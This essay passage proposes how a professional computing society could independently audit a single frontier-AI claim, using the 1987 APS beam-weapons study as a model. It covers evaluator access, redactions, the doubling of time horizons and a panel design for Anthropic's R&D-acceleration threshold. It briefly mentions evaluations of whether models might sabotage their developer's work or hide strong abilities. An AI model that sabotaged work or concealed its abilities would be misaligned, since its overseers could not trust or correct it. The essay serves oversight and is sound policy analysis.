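A computing society could probably assess one well-chosen claim about frontier AI as thoroughly as the physicists assessed beam weapons, but not frontier AI as a whole. For their 1987 study, the physicists had a sponsor willing to open its files, rules about what they could publish, colleagues from the weapons laboratories and money from private foundations. They also had equations for calculating how many megawatts a military requirement demanded. A society studying AI could find some version of everything except the equations, which exist for only a few kinds of claim.

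### Would a developer open its files?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given an independent evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as data on computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

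A society would therefore be asking for something that companies already grant, though METR got it only after a year of smaller reviews. In 1987 only SDIO could open the programme's files, but a society studying AI could ask more than one company. If one developer refused, the society could examine another's claim and tell the public who had refused.

Competition between AI companies makes it harder to put insiders on the panel. Five of the fifteen physicists in the APS study worked for the armed forces, a weapons laboratory or a defence laboratory, and none of these employers was a commercial rival of SDIO. Anthropic would be very unlikely to let an OpenAI researcher read its training records, and an Anthropic researcher would be judging their own employer. People who have left the industry are probably the best substitute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026)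 recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

Money should be easier to find. Two foundations gave the physicists a total of $400,000. In an August 2026 funding update, METR reported commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donors are willing to pay for outside scrutiny of AI. But an AI panel also has to run the models, and developers have given METR free use of theirs. A society could avoid depending on developers in this way by paying for its own computing.

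### What replaces a security clearance?

A clearance lets the government punish people who leak, and classification rules at least define what counts as secret. A company relies instead on a private confidentiality agreement. Someone who breaks it usually faces a lawsuit and loses access, and the company can define its secrets as broadly as the other side will accept.

Evaluators have had to build their own substitute for the clearance system. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. A society's volunteers would need similar precautions. They would also attract thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed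 they had reached nothing sensitive. Volunteers with university laptops would be easier targets, so they should read the most sensitive records only on the developer's premises.

Who may delete text matters more, and METR accepted several different arrangements in 2026. In a March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) counted five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety, and METR told readers whether it thought each label fair. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under harsher terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to small changes.

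The closest parallel to the 1987 study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

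Publishing a recipe for faster AI research would help every competitor, which is a real concern. But that concern is also a reason to remove nearly anything useful, since the records that best explain why Anthropic is speeding up are the ones a rival would most want. The physicists could often replace a secret figure with their own calculation from published physics, whereas METR could not calculate what was in Anthropic's training records and so had nothing to replace the removed evidence.

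The physicists had leverage in March 1987 because they could refuse to publish. A society would have the same leverage today only if its agreement allowed it to refuse. In METR's pilot with the four companies, any participant could withdraw silently, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced that rule and how hard it resisted redactions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

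A society that wants to make only one study has less to lose. It could publish a dated list of the records it requested and the developer's answers, and let readers judge any refusal for themselves. It cannot subpoena records, but it could give the list to legislators so that a committee would know exactly which ones to ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to see METR's full report.

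The society could also test public models without permission. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which would legally protect researchers who test AI in good faith and follow accepted practices. Legal protection may not be enough, though. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That is sensible, but the same safeguards could stop an outside cryptographer from testing what the models can do. The society would need the developer to lift them for approved accounts.

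### Could the study finish in time?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

so the delays of 1987 would look like this today:

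| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG's review of the lattice papers | 2 weeks | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| APS study, from submission to the Pentagon until release | 7 months | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| APS study, by Patel's count | 21 months | 5.8 | 57 times |
| APS study, from the Council's decision until release | 41 months | 11.4 | About 2,700 times |

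If a panel began its study when models could manage one-hour tasks, models would be managing 57-hour tasks by the time it published 21 months later. The factor depends on the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would lower the factor to 38 but still leave the study out of date.

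The same formula gives how long a finding will stay true. If a model falls short of some requirement by a factor G, and the trend continues, the gap closes in 3.6 × log₂(G) months. A tenfold gap closes in a year and a hundredfold gap in two. The excimer laser of 1987 needed at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse, a gap that would close in four years at this pace. SDIO's complaint that the physicists had taken a "snapshot-in-time" was weak in 1987, but it would often be right about a study of AI.

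These calculations apply only to abilities that grow like the time horizon, which METR measures largely on software tasks. Other abilities lag. For example, according to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Claims about a fixed object don't go out of date in this way either. If a particular model passed a particular test in July, that is still true in December, though it may interest fewer people.

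A standing body could save the most time. The APS needed a year to assemble its study group, and at the current pace AI time horizons would grow tenfold in that year, before the review had even begun. A society could instead keep a list of vetted experts and a contract that developers had already signed. But a permanent panel would come to depend on developers inviting it back, as METR does, so it would be safer to draw a new panel from the list for each claim.

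Narrow questions are also quicker to answer. The cryptographers of CIRG needed only two weeks because they had one main attack to assess and one set of standards to compare it with. They also dated the result and called it an initial assessment. Brundage and colleagues go further and ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For a capability gap, the society could print an expiry date calculated from the formula.

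### Which claims suit the method

The physicists' method requires a definite quantity and an accepted way to compare what exists with what is needed. Security results often have both. The CIRG panel could compare the number of operations the new attack requires with the strength of the standards because cryptographers agree on how to count operations. The method also suits a capability if the developer states the task, the conditions and the success rate, since a panel can then repeat the test.

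A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can also suit such a study, because a panel can check whether the evidence supports each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument on misaligned models as eight numbered claims. A panel could judge, for example, whether the tests support the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, without having to decide whether AI is safe in general.

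METR's May review of Anthropic's February report shows how useful it can be to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR found too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

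The method suits forecasts badly, even forecasts that start from a measurement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) started from METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic and asked whether AI that improves AI would set off an accelerating loop. He split the loop into three steps: better models do more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. He became much surer that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately surer about the loop, because a shortage of computing power could still slow the second step. The physicists also worked through a chain of steps, from the missile's skin back to the laser, but they had equations for most of them. Nobody has equations for the steps in Davidson's loop, so a panel could measure the recent speed-up but would have little authority to predict what follows.

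A panel would also struggle with any claim that lacks an agreed unit, such as a company's boast that its new model is a big improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, two panels could look at the same models and reasonably disagree about whether progress was speeding up. The society could still report which measure a company had chosen and whether another would lead to a different conclusion.

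Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing should not be the priority, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on experts who read confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A professional society would need some of both approaches. It could refuse to review a vague claim until the developer restated it with a number, which would be useful even if no study followed.

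### A design for one claim

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a claim that would suit such a study. Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim includes a number and a date, and it bears on a threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches that threshold when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when it is plausible that AI doing the research is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

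People who have looked closely disagree with the company's wording. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought the company had already met it.

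The society would ask whether, by 15 July 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at least twice as fast as in the earlier period, and how much of the speedup came from AI. The panel would use Anthropic's policy as it stood that day, because the company had recently updated this threshold and could do so again. The physicists had no fixed target, because SDIO changed its plans while they worked.

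The panel would also have to choose its method before seeing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures in METR's November assessment. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An analyst who wanted an estimate above two, or one below it, could easily find a method that produced it. Similarly, Canavan and the physicists reached very different results because they put different spot sizes and ranges into the same equations.

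Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how it is worded. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would bring the pace to 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, seems to require only that the overall pace double and that AI be a plausible cause, but the panel should get the company to confirm this in writing before the panel starts work.

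METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use for each kind of training, measures of how training was going, internal forecasts and estimates of AI's contribution, and interviewed staff about 15 times. The panel would need the same records in their original form, and any analyses Anthropic tried and dropped. It would also want individual survey answers, given the miscounted reply in February. Unreleased models matter as much here as the secret power output of the best chemical laser did in 1987. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the internal models make that hard to argue.

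When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The panel could gather new evidence by asking Anthropic to run its old and new models on fresh tasks that no company had trained on. If the speed-up stayed near 1.9, the index would look sound, but if it fell towards 1.4, the panel would have good reason to doubt the index.

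The remaining rules come from what went well or badly in the society's earlier work:

| Part of the design | Rule | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Twelve people: statisticians, economists who measure productivity, and AI researchers, including some former employees of developers | Members from Sandia and the Air Force's laser laboratory made the 1987 findings hard to dismiss as ignorant |
| Conflicts | No directly held shares in a developer, no job talks with one, a year since the last paid work; all other ties printed | Both sides suspected the physicists of bias, and many had links to SDI money |
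| Reviewers | Six people without close ties to the panel, plus the best-informed critic available | About half the 1987 review committee had ties to the authors, and Canavan found the errors only after publication |
| Access | Original records; two members read the most sensitive ones and vouch for them | Accounts still differ on whether the physicists saw documents or only briefings |
| Deletions | Ten working days, for reasons agreed at the start; each cut marked, with its effect on the findings; no silent withdrawal | Clearance took 197 days, and the authors recovered text by refusing to publish without it |
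| Last check | Someone who did not write the text compares the summary with the chapters after every cut | The wrong laser power stayed in the summary after the authors had corrected chapter 3 |
| Reply | Anthropic and outside critics get ten days to answer, and the society prints their answers with the report | Teller and Seitz complained that the critics could not publish alongside the study |
| Corrections | The calculation goes online as a working file; a named editor answers reported errors within two weeks and keeps old versions visible | The society took its faulty 2022 report off its website and replaced it three years later |
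| Policy | The society's council issues no statement on AI policy for two months, and never in the same document | The APS Council published its views on SDI a day after the study, and 14 of the people behind the study objected |

The two-month silence is a compromise. Richard Wilson recommended six months, but by then the time horizon would have more than tripled, and legislators would probably have turned to other issues. Panel members could give their own opinions sooner if they made clear that they were speaking for themselves.

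The society should also offer Anthropic a way to protect secrets without removing evidence. The panel could publish computing use as an index, with October 2025 set to 100, so that readers could follow the trend without learning how many chips the company had. This approach will not work for everything, since any description of a new training method would reveal sensitive information.

A computing society could offer a right of reply by copying SDIO, the physicists' old opponent. SDIO's *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons* listed the physicists' report first, and also included the programme's objections and the critics' statement. John Hammond, who ran SDIO's directed-energy office, wrote that it supported "informed, vigorous debate". The Pentagon had thus published both sides together within about a month of the study's release, which the American Physical Society had not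 done.

The amount of work looks manageable. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Twelve panel members each giving one day a week over the same period would supply about 26. They would also need paid staff to handle data and contracts, and busy people often give less time than they promise. According to Physics Today, the physicists committed to spending a large portion of their time on the study, and it still came out a year late.

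The panel might well conclude that the data could not show whether the speed-up was above or below two. That finding would be useful because it would mean that the company had sounded more certain than it was when it told the public "not yet", and that a safety rule with a threshold of exactly two needs a better way to measure the speed-up or a wider margin.

### The case against trying

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for a developer or hope to. The physicists had ties to SDI too, but their report's conclusions did not affect a Sandia engineer's salary, whereas a report on AI might change the value of a researcher's shares. Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation adds to the difficulty. Professors may now own a little of the company through a pension fund without knowing it. A panel reading the company's unpublished records would also hold information that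 could move the share price, so the company's lawyers would have a new reason to control when the panel published.

A society can reduce the problem by excluding people with direct holdings, banning members from trading and recruiting from neighbouring fields. The question about Anthropic's research speed is largely one of statistics and measurement, so most of the panel don't need to have trained a large model. But a strict rule would make the panel's knowledge less current. After a year away from a developer, a former employee's inside knowledge would date from models with about a tenth of today's time horizon. Publishing the calculation helps more than any of these rules, because critics can then check it even if they distrust the people who made it.

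Disagreement within the field is harder to deal with. Physicists disagreed about SDI, but the study's authors and their critics accepted the same equations. In AI, even people with full access can be unsure how to interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. A panel that had to reach a consensus on such material would probably settle for a vague conclusion. It could instead publish each member's estimate, the reasons for it, and which fact would change it. The result would be harder to quote but would give readers a more accurate idea of how much the experts know.

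The developer might also benefit more than the public. A company could advertise that a learned society had reviewed its safety claims, even if the panel had checked only one number and found it doubtful. Richard DeLauer hoped in 1983 that a study would help unite scientific opinion behind the President's aims, and an AI company might have similar hopes. The society could forbid the company to use the society's name in advertising or in papers for investors, and could state the limits of its finding in the first paragraph of its report. But it could not control what other people made of the report, and AI is now at least as political as missile defence was in 1987.

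A more practical objection is that METR already does this work with more money, full-time staff and better access. A society that repeated METR's assessment from scratch would probably do it more slowly and no better. But METR needs to return to the same companies, and it has openly described how this affects its choices. In the pilot with four companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

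A society might therefore do better to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A society has no such power, but five or six of its members could read METR's unredacted assessment, test whether its conclusions follow from the hidden evidence, and publish a page or two of findings. George Pake's committee gave the public a similar assurance in 1987 about the secret data behind the physicists' conclusions. The job would take weeks instead of months, and Anthropic would have to show its secrets to only a few more people.
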